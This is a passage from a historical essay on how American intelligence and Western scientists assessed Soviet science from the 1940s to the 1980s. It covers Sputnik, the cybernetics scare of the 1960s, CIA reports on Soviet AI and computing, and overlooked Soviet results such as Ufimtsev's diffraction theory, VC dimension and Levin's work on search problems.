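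Stalin had sources besides Flerov. Högselius and Klüppelberg date the first secret reports of British and American work to shortly after the German invasion of June 1941 in *Bomb Geographies*. The archivists who published a letter by Kurchatov, the physicist in charge of the Soviet project, say that both scientists and spies prompted Stalin to start a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943.

American analysts could not have used Flerov's method to date the Soviet bomb. A sudden gap in the journals was good evidence that a secret programme existed, which was what Flerov wanted to know. The Americans already knew that a Soviet programme existed and wanted to know when it would succeed, but the gap would have looked the same whether the bomb was close or years away.

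### The announcements before Sputnik

The Soviet Union discussed its satellite plans publicly before Sputnik, so analysts did not have to infer them from silence. Ryan and Keeley (2017), in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, trace the public record back to December 1953, when the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences said that a satellite was becoming practical. In April 1955 the Soviet Union announced a commission on interplanetary travel. That July the White House said that the United States would launch a satellite during the International Geophysical Year, and the Soviet government soon promised to do the same. According to a NASA history, Pravda reported the plans in 1955, and delegates to an astronautics congress in Copenhagen heard about them the same year. In June 1957 the amateur magazine *Radio* published V. Vakhnin's article on how to tune in to the satellite, but no American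 acted on it. That summer a Soviet scientist told the press that the launch would come "in the next few months".

Other Soviet statements suggested a later launch. In April 1956 the CIA reported that Leonid Sedov, whom it regarded as the programme's lead scientist, had said the satellites might not be ready during the geophysical year. The agency could not tell whether he was admitting to difficulties or trying to make the Americans relax. On 30 September 1957, four days before Sputnik's launch, it reported another Soviet scientist's remark that the satellite was still undergoing tests.

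F. J. Krieger's casebooks of Soviet writing on astronautics, compiled at RAND, offered a fuller picture. *Behind the Sputniks* (Krieger, 1957), which replaced an earlier version from the same year, traced the subject from the turn of the century to the launch of Sputnik. It showed a long and serious Soviet interest in space, with writing on satellites, flights to the Moon and the planets, the biology of space travel and television broadcasts from space stations. Krieger also presented Soviet space research as part of a "struggle for world domination", but the technical articles were poor evidence for that claim. Soviet officials do not seem to have seen the launch as a major political success at first. According to NASA, they reacted casually and began boasting only when they saw the effect abroad.

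Official estimates of the launch date were good. In December 1955 American intelligence thought the Soviet Union could orbit a simple satellite by 1958. A month later the CIA's scientific office brought that forward to late 1956 or early 1957, if Moscow spared no expense. The formal estimate of March 1957 said the Soviet Union could launch one that year and would "probably make a major effort" to be first.

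The CIA was careful to distinguish the Soviets' ability to launch a satellite from a forecast of when they would. In July, its director, Allen Dulles, told the Defense Department that his staff did not have enough evidence to say how probable any launch date was. In a 1958 review, the CIA admitted that it had been proud of its estimate, "yet we had not predicted that the Soviets would launch a satellite". The Soviets may not have had a firm date until quite late. Their engineers had planned to launch a more elaborate satellite first, but it was not ready, so they hurriedly built a simpler one.

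Eloise Page, who collected scientific intelligence for the CIA, remembered it differently. She said that by May 1957 her office had dozens of reports and knew that the launch would come between 20 September and 4 October. A committee wanted to tell policymakers, but its head, Colonel Jack White, refused because the information came from the Soviets and he didn't believe anything they said in public. Ryan and Keeley found no report from before July that gave September or October, so Page may have misremembered the month. If she was right about White, he rejected correct information because of its source.

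### Why people were surprised

A firmer launch date would probably not have changed much at the White House. President Eisenhower had known about the Soviet plans for years. The CIA had argued since 1954 that the first country to launch a satellite would gain prestige, and his National Security Council agreed in May 1955. His administration nevertheless chose the Navy's Vanguard rocket, which could carry better scientific instruments but would not be ready before 1958. The Army had offered to launch a year earlier with a rocket based on one it already had. Eisenhower wanted to keep the satellite separate from the military missile programme and did not think he was in a race.

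The public knew much less. On the morning of the launch, the New York Times ran a front-page story about a Soviet scientist's briefing on his country's research rockets, but the story did not mention Sputnik. The CIA had briefed only a few senior members of Congress on the satellite. William Minshall, the Ohio congressman who said the agency had been "asleep at the switch", was almost certainly not among them. Eisenhower did not tell reporters on 9 October that intelligence had warned him, so his calm looked like complacency.

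Soviet claims also had little credibility. In August, Moscow had announced a successful test of an intercontinental missile, and the CIA's deputy director told a congressional subcommittee that he could neither confirm nor deny it. People who doubted the missile also had reason to doubt the satellite. Once the satellite was in orbit, the missile claim looked believable, and that was more frightening than the satellite itself.

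Newspapers accused the CIA of giving no warning of Sputnik, and some blamed a failure to read Soviet journals. In a confidential article, Bagnall called the publicity about the journals "misleading and erroneous", and he was largely right. CIA staff were already screening the journals, and the agency's analysts were studying what Soviet officials said about the satellite. The best evidence for the newspapers' side is the overlooked notice in *Radio*, but it gave frequencies and no launch date. A reader could have prepared the right receivers but would not have known when to switch them on. The charge of unread journals fits the atomic bomb better, although the journals could not have supplied the date of that test either.

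Ryan and Keeley, writing in the CIA's own journal, call Sputnik an intelligence success. That is fair with regard to the president, but less so if White did withhold the date. The main failure came at the last step, when officials had to decide what to do with the warning. Eisenhower judged that coming second would matter little, and his administration did almost nothing to prepare the country for it. It could have told Americans that summer to expect a Soviet satellite without revealing secrets, because Soviet scientists were already saying publicly that one was coming.

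## The alarm over Soviet cybernetics, 1957–1970

After Sputnik, Americans had good reason to take Soviet scientists' public plans seriously. Within a few years, those plans included managing the whole Soviet economy through a network of computers. Supporters of the network called their science cybernetics, which in the Soviet Union also covered research on artificial intelligence. CIA analysts read these scientists' publications and warned that their work could decide the Cold War. The Soviet Union never built the network, although capable people spent years trying.

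### From pseudoscience to Party programme

Norbert Wiener, an American mathematician, introduced cybernetics in 1948 as the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Its central idea is feedback. A thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with the chosen setting, and switches the heating on or off to close the gap. Wiener and his colleagues thought that bodies, brains and societies regulated themselves in a similar way, so the same mathematics might describe them all. A planned economy fits the idea well. Factories report their output, and planners compare the reports with the plan and send out new orders. Computers might do this much faster than clerks.

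Soviet newspapers and journals attacked cybernetics in Stalin's last years. The historian Slava Gerovitch notes in *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009) that critics called it both a pseudoscience and an effective tool for building modern weapons. *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics* (Peters, 2012) finds that the campaign had more to do with hostility to America than with anything Wiener had written.

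Anatoly Kitov, an army engineer, found Wiener's book in a secret library in 1952 and decided it was serious science. He and his former teacher, the mathematician Aleksei Lyapunov, offered an article to a leading philosophy journal, whose editors told them to get the Communist Party's permission. Party officials wanted to see public lectures first, so the two men lectured in 1953 and 1954. The article came out in 1955 with a third author, Sergei Sobolev, who had worked on the Soviet atomic bomb and was hard to accuse of disloyalty.

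The name "cybernetics" soon became useful to scientists whose own subjects had been in trouble under Stalin. Geneticists could call their work biological cybernetics, and mathematical economists could call theirs economic cybernetics. The Academy of Sciences had a Council for Cybernetics from 1959, chaired by the engineer and admiral Aksel Berg. In October 1961, just before a Party congress, the council published the book *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism*. Khrushchev told the congress that it was "imperative" to use cybernetics and computers more widely in industry, research and planning. The new Party programme listed cybernetics among the sciences that would help build communism.

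### Ford's warning

The CIA was worried even before the congress. In August 1961 its senior research staff reported that the Soviets were ready to use cybernetic methods to shape society as a whole. The agency set up a special branch to study the subject, and John Ford, a specialist on Russia, led its task force. The task force warned that computers might make Soviet industry productive enough to disrupt world markets.

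On 15 October 1962 Ford gave an informal talk at the house of Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense. His audience included the president's brother, Attorney General Robert Kennedy. The talk ended early when news arrived that the Soviet Union had put missiles in Cuba. Two days later, Ford sent a summary to Arthur Schlesinger, a historian and special assistant to the president. Ford wrote that the communist countries had a joint programme to win the Cold War through cybernetics, while the United States had "neither a program, nor a philosophy" for it. He wrote as a private citizen, because the CIA had taken no official position on Soviet cybernetics.

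Schlesinger wrote to Robert Kennedy on 20 October, in the middle of the missile crisis. He warned that by 1970 the Soviet Union might have a radically new way of running industry, with self-teaching computers managing whole groups of factories by closed-loop control, in which a machine measures a process and adjusts it without waiting for a person. He concluded that "we are finished" if Americans went on neglecting cybernetics.

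In November he raised the matter with the president, who asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to have a panel compare American and Soviet work. Wiesner knew the field well, having headed the electrical engineering department at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and he regarded Wiener as his mentor. His panel included the economist Kenneth Arrow, the mathematician John Tukey, the psychologist George Miller and Willis Ware, a computer engineer at RAND. It met several times in 1963, but the study stopped after Kennedy died and Wiesner resigned.

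The evidence of what the panel thought is therefore patchy, but consistent. Gerovitch quotes Arrow's view that Soviet mathematical planning was no more than the planning research American companies were already doing. Arrow also thought the Soviets were collecting a huge amount of economic data without knowing how to use it. He wrote this on 1 November 1962, four weeks before Kennedy asked for the panel, so it was his initial opinion rather than a result of the panel's work. Herbert Simon, an artificial intelligence researcher who also took part, recalled in 1991 that the panel had dismissed the CIA's document as "a fairy story". He added that a frightening report would have brought his own field all the money it could use. That the researchers passed up this funding is some reason to trust them, although Simon was recalling it almost thirty years later.

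In February 1963 Wiesner received a manuscript by George Paloczi-Horvath, a Hungarian émigré, who predicted that Americans would soon worry about a "computer-gap" and a "programmer-gap" instead of a missile gap. Wiesner thought the idea of a cybernetics gap "ridiculous in the extreme", but he sponsored Paloczi-Horvath's further research. In 1964 he went to the Soviet Union to look for results of Soviet cybernetics. The only modern automated factory he could find bottled champagne. He could not have seen everything, especially in military industry, but Schlesinger's forecast was about industry in general and had only six years left to come true.

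The dates in Gerovitch's account make it hard to believe Peters's suggestion that the missile crisis may have calmed the alarm. Peters's reason is that the administration reviewed Soviet cybernetics after the crisis and decided it was not an urgent threat. But Schlesinger wrote his most alarming letter during the crisis and went to the president after it. The CIA then sent a secret report on cybernetics to about a hundred people across the government in February 1964, and Ford gave a public paper on the subject that November. As late as 1967 Colonel Raymond Sleeper, head of the Foreign Technology Division, the part of the Air Force that translated Russian by computer, was warning that Moscow might impose a computerised system of control on Americans.

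From 1963 the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) nevertheless gave generous funding to Simon's field, artificial intelligence, at MIT and elsewhere. J. C. R. Licklider, who ran the programme, divided his time between ARPA and Wiesner's office and knew several of the panel's members. Gerovitch thinks that the alarm drew officials' attention to this kind of research while also making the word "cybernetics" politically suspect. That is possible, but these connections show only that Licklider would have known about the alarm. He had been arguing for closer cooperation between people and computers since 1960, before Ford's task force alarmed White House officials.

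### Reading Soviet research on artificial intelligence

The CIA's 1964 report on Soviet artificial intelligence research is probably the nearest Cold War equivalent to today's assessments of foreign AI. The analysts relied chiefly on open Soviet literature received by 1 May 1964. Outsiders could not check their work until 2018, when the agency released the report to the website The Black Vault (2018).

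Nobody had agreed on how to judge AI research, a difficulty that still troubles anyone who compares two countries' work in the field. An American specialist who found no Soviet work like his own would rate the Soviets poorly, and his rivals at home would reply that the Soviets had sensibly avoided a dead end. The analysts tried to get round this by choosing problems that most researchers shared: searching for solutions, recognising patterns, learning, planning and generalising from examples. They judged the two countries about equal on these problems taken together.

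Some of the evidence was good. Mark Aizerman's group in Moscow had trained a machine to tell five handwritten digits apart. It learned from 40 examples of each digit and then identified 83 to 89% of new ones correctly. A second method needed only ten examples of each and made no mistakes on the five digits, although its score fell to 85% on all ten digits. These results were specific enough to compare with American ones, and the analysts noticed that Aizerman's second method closely resembled one in an American device for identifying sonar contacts. The American device was about to enter service, while Aizerman's method was a laboratory experiment. The comparison supported the view that the two countries were equal in ideas and suggested that the United States led in using them.

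Other evidence was much weaker. The analysts thought that the unusual freedom with which Soviet scientists discussed artificial intelligence proved how much the regime valued it. At a Moscow conference in June 1962, about 1,000 specialists had argued over whether a machine could think. The physiologist Pyotr Anokhin said that machines could only solve problems people had set them, by methods people had given them. Viktor Glushkov, who headed the cybernetics institute in Kiev, replied that a machine might become cleverer than a person or a group, though not than human society as a whole. Such open discussion was poor evidence of high priority, because a government that expected important weapons from this research might well have kept these arguments out of print, as it had done with atomic physics.

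The analysts' estimate of speed was doubtful too. They had compared papers from a 1961 symposium in Kiev with papers from a 1959 American conference on self-organising systems. The topics and standard were similar, so they put the Soviets two to three years behind in that subfield. By 1964 they thought the Soviets were level with the West across the whole field and would continue to progress at least as fast. If the subfield had been typical, Soviet researchers would have had to do five or six years' worth of American work in about three years. The analysts attributed the apparent speed to official support, but they did not measure how much money or computer time that support had brought. They also conceded that the Soviets had apparently not published a significant part of their work on learning and self-organising systems. For some conference papers, the analysts had only the titles.

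The analysts predicted that important Soviet theoretical results were very likely within five years, and that Soviet engineers would probably be able to build the equipment once the theory was ready. Soviet work on the mathematics of learning soon showed that the first forecast was sound. The second was weak because the journals contained almost no information about how well Soviet factories made computers.

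### Counting institutes and computer centres

Two years later, the analysts relied more on counts. The CIA's *Major Developments in the Sovbloc Cybernetics Programs in 1965* (1966) listed six new cybernetics institutes, which roughly doubled the Soviet total. It also listed at least four new journals, at least six major conferences and more than 100 computer centres that the analysts had not seen before. The analysts concluded from these figures and the year's published research that Soviet progress in cybernetics was accelerating.

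Several of the new developments were older than they appeared. The institutes in Yerevan and Baku were existing computer centres that the authorities had reorganised. One of the six conferences had taken place in December 1964, but no report of it appeared until July 1965. The analysts' best source on computer control in industry was a 1965 volume of papers from a conference held in November 1963. The analysts understood the problem of lag. They wrote that the 1965 edition of a large Soviet index to cybernetics research covered literature "much of which goes back to 1964 or earlier". They therefore also looked at works published that year, but a book printed in 1965 could be just as out of date as the index.

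The computer centres were the most impressive figure. The number that the CIA knew of rose from 240 in December 1964 to 350 in December 1965. A footnote describes the additional 110 as centres "built or identified" during the year, and these are very different things. What the analysts had was

centres known = centres in existence × share of them known

As an invented example, suppose the Soviet Union had 400 computer centres in both 1964 and 1965. If the CIA knew of 60% of them in the first year and 87.5% in the second, its count would have risen from 240 to 350 even though the total had not changed. New journals and more conferences would raise the known share, because scientists give their institutes' names when they publish. Extra effort by a CIA branch whose job was to look for cybernetics would raise it too.

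Even a perfect count could not have shown that growth was accelerating, because two totals give only one year's growth, with no earlier year to compare it to. If the total for December 1963 had been 100, for example, the Soviets would have added 140 centres in 1964 and only 110 in 1965, so growth would have slowed.

For Poland, the analysts had found plans for 57 computers in 27 centres. For the Soviet Union, they gave the number of centres but not the number of computers. A count of centres is a poor measure of computing power if most of them are small, and it gives no indication of whether they can exchange data.

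The name "cybernetics" made all the counts less reliable. By the mid-1960s it covered so much that the Soviet index had more than 80 main headings, from queueing theory to mathematical genetics. Peters describes leading Soviet mathematicians who could not agree on a definition. The biologist Nikolai Timofeev-Ressovsky jokingly used "cybernetics" in his letters to mean a mess. When a linguist or a geneticist adopted the label for protection, the field appeared to grow, although nobody had started any new research or brought the computerised economy any closer.

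The CIA analysts reported evidence against their own conclusion. They wrote in the summary that the Soviets were "still at an early stage" with the national network. They blamed the weakness of Soviet computing on poor production technology in industry, and thought the new BESM-6 computer would not be widely available for years. The BESM-6 could do up to a million operations a second, but its equipment for reading and printing data was of a kind the Americans had had for six years.

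The analysts' strongest contrary evidence came from Americans who attended a Soviet conference on automatic control in September 1965, held in Odessa and on a ship in the Black Sea. The visitors' general impression was that most Soviet computer control was still being planned or was in limited use, processing and displaying data for human operators. Most of the work had not reached closed-loop control, which Schlesinger had feared would run Soviet industry by 1970. The analysts reported this impression on the eighth page, but it belonged in the summary, next to the claim of acceleration.

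### One computer in a school

Gerovitch compared the CIA's statements with Soviet records and memoirs. The Central Economic Mathematical Institute, which opened in Moscow in 1963, was responsible for much of the economic planning work.

| CIA report | What the analysts wrote | What Gerovitch found |
|---|---|---|
| February 1964 | Architects were drawing up plans for the centre of an economic information system, on a chosen site in Moscow | The institute worked in a few rooms without a computer, and builders finished its own premises only in the mid-1970s |
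| January 1965 | Local computer centres would have regional connections by 1967 | The institute received its first computer in 1967 and put it in a local high school |
| October 1966 | 350 computer centres "might become nodes" in a national network | The centres rarely had more than one machine and had no network connection |

The institute's first computer was a Ural-14B, a slow and unreliable machine with little memory. The staff linked it to a BESM-6 at their Leningrad branch to run a few experimental simulations, and this pair was the institute's first network. Lithuania had only nine computers in 1968. A census in January 1970 counted about 5,500 in the Soviet Union, against 62,500 in the United States. The CIA had written that several thousand centres might one day join a Soviet network, which would have taken a large part of the country's computers.

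Gerovitch says that the CIA "wildly overestimated" the threat. That is fair for the first two statements in the table, which gave a site and a date, but the 1966 statement is more cautious. The analysts had said that the work was at an early stage, and a centre with one computer can later be connected to a network. Their main mistake that year was concluding that progress was speeding up.

The economists' difficulties were political as well as technical. Computerised planning threatened officials whose power came from controlling information and decisions. *InterNyet* (Gerovitch, 2008) describes a "maze" of Party and government agencies that debated the proposals for a network and sent them back for revision. In the mid-1960s the economists asked the Ministry of Defence to open the network it was building to civilian use. The ministry replied that it already got as much money as it asked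 for, while the economists got nothing: "If we cooperate, neither of us will get any money." The institute eventually dropped the national system and concentrated on mathematical models.

### Advocates and the state

According to Gerovitch, the analysts seem to have confused the enthusiasm of Soviet cyberneticists with government policy. This explanation is persuasive because Berg, Glushkov and their colleagues wrote the books and founded the journals, and they needed to convince the state to fund their work. An official who opposed the network had no reason to write an article about it, since he could ask for another review of the proposal. The CIA was therefore reading mostly the advocates' side of a Soviet argument, which they were losing in the ministries.

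But the analysts had official statements to go on as well as enthusiasts' claims. Khrushchev had endorsed cybernetics at the congress, and the Party had put it in its programme. In March 1965 a senior economic official announced plans to install computers at 119 factories and industrial complexes within two years. The sources for the 1966 report also include a March 1966 Izvestia article about a decree on a state network of computation centres. This was state policy, as any foreign reader would have concluded, but the analysts lacked evidence that the state would fund it and make its ministries obey.

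In the 1964 AI report, CIA analysts called the Soviet system "relatively monolithic" and said that better machine decisions would help it a great deal. They seem to have assumed that an article that passed the censor probably reflected what the leaders wanted, and that the ministries would carry it out. They would hardly have expected the American government to work like that. This was the reverse of mirror-imaging, because they thought the Soviet government was more different from their own than it was, when Soviet ministries also fought over budgets.

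Economists elsewhere in the CIA had evidence that should have raised doubts. They estimated that the Soviet economy had grown by less than 2.5% a year in 1962 and 1963, while the American economy grew by 5.5%. Time reported their conclusion that the Soviet Union was falling far behind. Slow growth made it less likely that the Soviet Union could afford to re-equip all of its industry by 1970. It did not rule out a later improvement through computers, and it might even have made Soviet leaders keener on them.

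Ford was also an advocate of cybernetics. He complained in his warnings to the White House that the United States had no cybernetics programme, and he later became president of the American Society for Cybernetics. He could still have been sincere, since a believer in the field would naturally find Soviet promises about it more plausible than Wiesner or Arrow did, and would see greater danger in American neglect.

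Ford's best defence is that the network was a serious project. Peters (2009), in *Why the Soviet Internet Failed*, argues that Kitov was apparently the first person anywhere to propose a national computer network for civilian use. Others repeatedly tried to build one, and Peters attributes their failure partly to infighting over resources. The publisher's summary of his book *How Not to Network a Nation* describes numerous attempts between 1959 and 1989, backed by leading scientists. An intelligence agency would have been careless to ignore all this. Ford was right that the plan existed and that important people supported it, and he could not have known in 1962 how the ministries would treat it. By 1966, however, the analysts had four more years of evidence and still treated new institutes as progress towards the network. ARPA's network, the forerunner of the internet, went online in 1969,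 a year before Schlesinger's deadline.

### People who had seen the machines

RAND, whose researchers had studied Soviet writing on atomic physics and space travel, took a more practical approach to Soviet computing. In 1959 two of its computer scientists, Willis Ware and Paul Armer, were among eight American specialists who toured Soviet computing centres. *Soviet Computer Technology* (Ware, 1960) is a factual account of the trip that describes particular computers, the centres that used them, the training of students and the components then under development. It also lists the instructions for two of the Ural computers and includes an analysis of some magnetic cores, the small rings in which computers of the time stored data.

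An engineer can use such details to work out what a machine could do for an economic planner. Suppose the planner wants to know how much of each product the country must make, when making one product uses up others. With n products, this means solving n equations, which takes roughly 2n³/3 arithmetic operations by the standard method, or about 670 million for 1,000 products. One Soviet industrial computer in the CIA's 1966 report did around 5,000 operations a second, so it would have needed about 37 hours. The BESM-6, at its top speed, would have needed about 11 minutes. With 10,000 products the work is a thousand times greater, so the industrial computer would have needed about four years and the BESM-6 about eight days.

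Real machines would have been slower, because their memories could not hold so many figures. The calculation still shows why it matters which computers a country has. For the larger problem, 350 unconnected centres with slow machines would not have replaced one good computer. An analyst could have judged whether the centres on the CIA's list could handle such a problem only by finding out which computers they had.

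RAND also read the journals. According to its *Soviet Cybernetics Technology*, RAND began a series of translations and analyses in late 1961, partly because the 1959 visit had increased its interest. Ware (1963), in *Soviet cybernetics technology*, collected Soviet writing on cybernetics from 1959 to 1962, with commentary, as part of RAND's work for the Air Force. Ware and Holland (1963), in *Soviet Cybernetics Technology*, covered eight computers from the Soviet Union and its allies, and pointed out that an article on one of them, the BESM-II, contradicted other sources. People who had seen Soviet computers in person were better placed to notice such contradictions, and to care about them, than people who were counting articles.

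Edward Feigenbaum, an American artificial intelligence researcher, went to Moscow in the summer of 1960 as a delegate to a congress on automatic control. He also met Soviet psychologists, physiologists and computer scientists and visited some of their institutes. He later wrote an article covering Soviet research on artificial intelligence, machine translation and programming, as well as new Soviet computers. The CIA's 1964 report on artificial intelligence, by contrast, left out the ordinary use of digital computers to solve problems, which was what the economic planners needed.

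Visitors saw a biased sample, because Soviet hosts decided which rooms to open and were unlikely to show Americans the computers that served the missile programme. Their observations also went out of date, so what Ware saw in 1959 could not prove what the Soviets had in 1966. But his experience did reach the White House, because he sat on Wiesner's panel. The CIA also had a chance to learn from visitors when the Americans came back from the Black Sea in 1965, but it printed what they said without changing its conclusion.

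## Soviet results that Western readers missed or doubted, 1962–1989

The CIA overrated Soviet cybernetics partly because its analysts treated every new institute and journal as progress. But Western scientists and engineers sometimes underrated individual Soviet results, and made no use of them for years even when they could read the paper in English or had heard its author speak.

A Soviet result was delayed at three stages before it was used in the West: its author had to publish it, someone had to translate it into English, and a person who could use it had to find and understand it. Officials could measure the delay in translation, and they knew that the professional abstracting services ran six to eighteen months behind, but the delay in noticing a result could be measured only afterward.

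### Radar and the edges of an aircraft

When radar waves hit a metal aircraft, they drive electric currents in its skin, and those currents send out new waves, some of which return to the radar as an echo. An engineer who knows the currents can calculate the echo, but the exact currents on a complicated shape are very hard to find. A common shortcut, physical optics, treats each patch of metal that the radar illuminates as part of an endless flat sheet. This works well in the middle of a panel but badly near its edge, where the current behaves differently.

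The Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev kept the shortcut and corrected it:

current = current on an endless flat sheet + extra current near the edges

In *Method of Edge Waves in the Physical Theory of Diffraction*, Ufimtsev (1962) calculated the waves that the extra current sends out. According to Mir Titles' summary (2022), he dealt with metal bodies much larger than the wavelength, with breaks in their surface. An aircraft in front of a radar fits that description fairly well.

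The correction matters most when a designer has removed the main reflection. Engineers measure an echo's strength as a radar cross-section, in square metres. By the standard formulas, a flat metal plate one metre square, facing a radar with a wavelength of 3 centimetres, has a cross-section of about 14,000 square metres. If the designer tilts the plate, most of the energy reflects away from the radar, and a one-metre edge might contribute about a third of a square metre. An error in the edge calculation, negligible when the plate faces the radar, could then make the estimate badly wrong.

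The US Air Force's Foreign Technology Division produced an unclassified translation of the book in 1971. The released copy carries a warning that parts of it are illegible. In the mid-1970s Denys Overholser, a Lockheed engineer, realised he could use the theory to predict the radar echo of an aircraft made of flat panels. Lockheed's test aircraft, Have Blue, first flew in December 1977, and the F-117 stealth fighter followed in June 1981. IEEE's *Physical theory of diffraction* credits the theory with a central role in Lockheed's design methods.

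The Soviet Union seems to have made much less use of Ufimtsev's work. *Pytor Ufimtsev*, a page on a personal website, says that the work was almost completely ignored there. A personal website is weak evidence, but the book's open publication also suggests this. Soviet censors held back far more than American ones did, and they would probably have stopped this book if anyone had told them it could help hide an aircraft from radar.

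There are plausible reasons why nobody did. An aircraft made of flat panels is unstable, so a computer has to correct its flight continually, and no computer of the early 1960s could do this. When suitable computers arrived, the Americans had many more of them. They also had a stronger motive, since they wanted to fly past Soviet anti-aircraft missiles.

### When a machine can learn from examples

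Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis began working together in 1962 at the Moscow institute where Mark Aizerman's group was already training machines to recognise patterns. Gammerman and Vovk (2015) explain in *Alexey Chervonenkis's Bibliography* that the director liked his laboratories to compete, so he let a second one work on the same subject. The CIA's 1964 report on Soviet artificial intelligence described Aizerman's experiments, but his rivals Vapnik and Chervonenkis did the more important work.

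They wanted to know when a rule that fits the examples a machine has seen will also work on new ones. Suppose the machine chooses from N possible rules, and call a rule bad if it gets more than a share κ of new cases wrong. The chance that one particular bad rule gets *l* examples right is at most (1 − κ)<sup>*l*</sup>. The chance that at least one bad rule does so is therefore at most N times as large. To keep that chance below η, it is enough to have

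*l* ≥ (ln N + ln(1/η)) / κ

With an allowed error of 5% and a 1% risk of failure, the machine needs 231 examples for 1,000 rules and only 369 for a million.

Some distinguished colleagues thought that N did not belong in the formula. They argued that if any given bad rule was unlikely to fit the examples, the rule the machine chose was equally unlikely to be bad. Chervonenkis answered that a person picked at random in Moscow was very unlikely to have syphilis, but a person picked in a Moscow venereal clinic was much more likely to have it. Searching for the rule that fits best is similarly more likely to turn up a bad rule that fits the examples than picking a rule at random.

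The formula is useless if the number of rules is infinite, as it is when a machine separates points on a page with a straight line. In 1966 Vapnik and Chervonenkis got around this by counting the different ways the rules could divide a set of points into two groups. A straight line can divide three points in all 8 possible ways, but four points in at most 14 of 16 ways and ten points in at most 92 of 1,024. They proved that for any family of rules, the count either doubles with every new point indefinitely or eventually grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of points.

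The VC dimension of a family of rules, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the largest number of points that the family can divide into two groups in every possible way. For straight lines on a page, it is three. A machine can reliably learn from examples, whatever their source, only if its rules are too limited to fit every possible set of answers, because otherwise a perfect fit would not show that it had learned anything.

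Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis had trouble publishing their work on uniform convergence. In 1966 they sent a short note to the Academy of Sciences' journal, hoping that Andrei Kolmogorov, the leading Soviet mathematician, would present it. He passed it to a colleague, Boris Gnedenko, who eventually told them that their work was not statistics. The director of their institute presented the note instead in October 1967. Only two lines of the manuscript had changed, but the journal moved it from probability theory to cybernetics.

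Vapnik and Chervonenkis's note was quickly translated into English. *In hindsight* (Bottou, 2013) dates the American Mathematical Society's translation to 1968, the year the note appeared in Russian, although Bottou's earlier slides, *About the origins of the VC lemma* (Bottou, 2011), give 1969. Richard Dudley of MIT reviewed the note in 1969 and called the results "very interesting". His review helped Vapnik and Chervonenkis get permission to publish the proofs. *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (Vapnik and Chervonenkis, 1971) was available in both Russian and English in the same year.

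Western mathematicians noticed the work within about a year, but computer scientists didn't notice it until the 1980s. The phrase "Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension" seems to date from a 1986 paper by Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues. Its 1989 journal version, *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, showed that a finite dimension was the essential condition for learning in a model proposed by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant.

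Part of the reason is that few Western researchers were studying the theory of learning around 1970, as Bottou points out. That cannot be the whole explanation, because ARPA had funded artificial intelligence research since 1963, and some of the researchers it funded were trying to make machines learn. The work also did not fit within a single field. Dudley received the 1974 book on pattern recognition from its authors but did not review it until 1979, because he did not know enough Russian or enough about pattern recognition.

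### Search problems in Moscow and Toronto

Some problems have answers that are hard to find but easy to check. One example is filling a grid with whole numbers from 1 to 100, given fixed numbers round the border and rules about which numbers may be neighbours. Anyone can check a finished grid quickly, but there are 100 billion billion ways to fill just ten empty cells, which is too many to try. Soviet mathematicians called such brute-force search *perebor*, and they had argued since the 1950s about when it was unavoidable.

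In 1971 Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov's, found that a grid puzzle and several other problems were universal, meaning that a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem whose answers are easy to check. Stephen Cook in Toronto published much the same discovery that year. Johnson (2012), in *A Brief History of NP-Completeness, 1954–2012*, recalls that MIT was teaching Cook's results by the autumn. In 1972 Richard Karp of Berkeley added 19 more problems, many of them famous, and the subject attracted intense interest in the United States.

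Levin talked about his work at seminars in Moscow and Leningrad in 1971 but was slow to publish it. In Boston University's *Hardness of Search Problems*, he says he thought his problems were of narrow interest and spent a long time trying to add better-known ones. He was also in political trouble. The authorities had refused him a doctorate that his examiners had approved, and he feared they would soon stop him from publishing, so he submitted several papers in the spring of 1972. *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (Levin, 1973) is two pages long and has no proofs.

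The English version of Levin's paper appeared in the same year as the Russian, but it was poor. Trakhtenbrot (1984), in *A Survey of Russian Approaches to Perebor (Brute-Force Search) Algorithms*, calls the Russian text absolutely crisp and the translation awkward and confusing. The English title mistranslated *perebor* as "sequential search", so a specialist scanning a list of titles could easily have passed over it. Trakhtenbrot, who had heard Levin lecture in Novosibirsk in 1972, thought that people in the West still did not really know in 1984 what Levin had done or when.

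A better translation would have removed only one of the obstacles, because Soviet papers of the time often left out proofs. In Computational Complexity's *The Levin Translation* (2024), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes having an AI model retranslate Levin's paper. He got a readable text after asking it to drop a puzzling reference to "mass problems". He also asked for the missing proofs, and the model produced some, with a note that they were educated guesses and might not match Levin's.

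Western readers lost little by missing the main result, because Cook and Karp had already published it. Missing the paper's second theorem was a greater loss. Levin had found a search method that is as fast as any other, apart from a constant factor and a small amount of extra time. One such method runs every possible program side by side and checks each answer they produce. The first program gets half of the computer's time, the second gets a quarter, and so on. If the twentieth program is the best one, it gets about a millionth of the time, so the search takes about a million times as long as that program would alone. That is far too slow to be practical, but the factor stays the same however large the problem becomes.

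*On Kolmogorov Machines and Related Issues* describes this theorem as virtually unknown for years, partly because Levin published it without a proof. Soviet colleagues missed it too. Trakhtenbrot's group in Novosibirsk never learned how the method worked, and Sazonov, a mathematician in the group, published his own version in 1980.

Soviet researchers also missed Western results. In March 1973 Soviet specialists at a conference for Kolmogorov's seventieth birthday had still not heard of Cook's or Karp's work on NP-completeness. Johnson writes that when they did take up the subject, they mostly learned it from the American papers. Levin emigrated to the United States in 1978, and Cook's theorem gradually became known as the Cook–Levin theorem.

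### A British laser in Moscow

The Soviet results on nuclear fusion were different, because everyone in the field heard about them at once. A fusion reactor would have to keep a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have split into electrons and charged nuclei, away from the chamber walls. A tokamak does this with a magnetic field in a doughnut-shaped chamber. A strong electric current through the plasma produces part of the field and heats the plasma.

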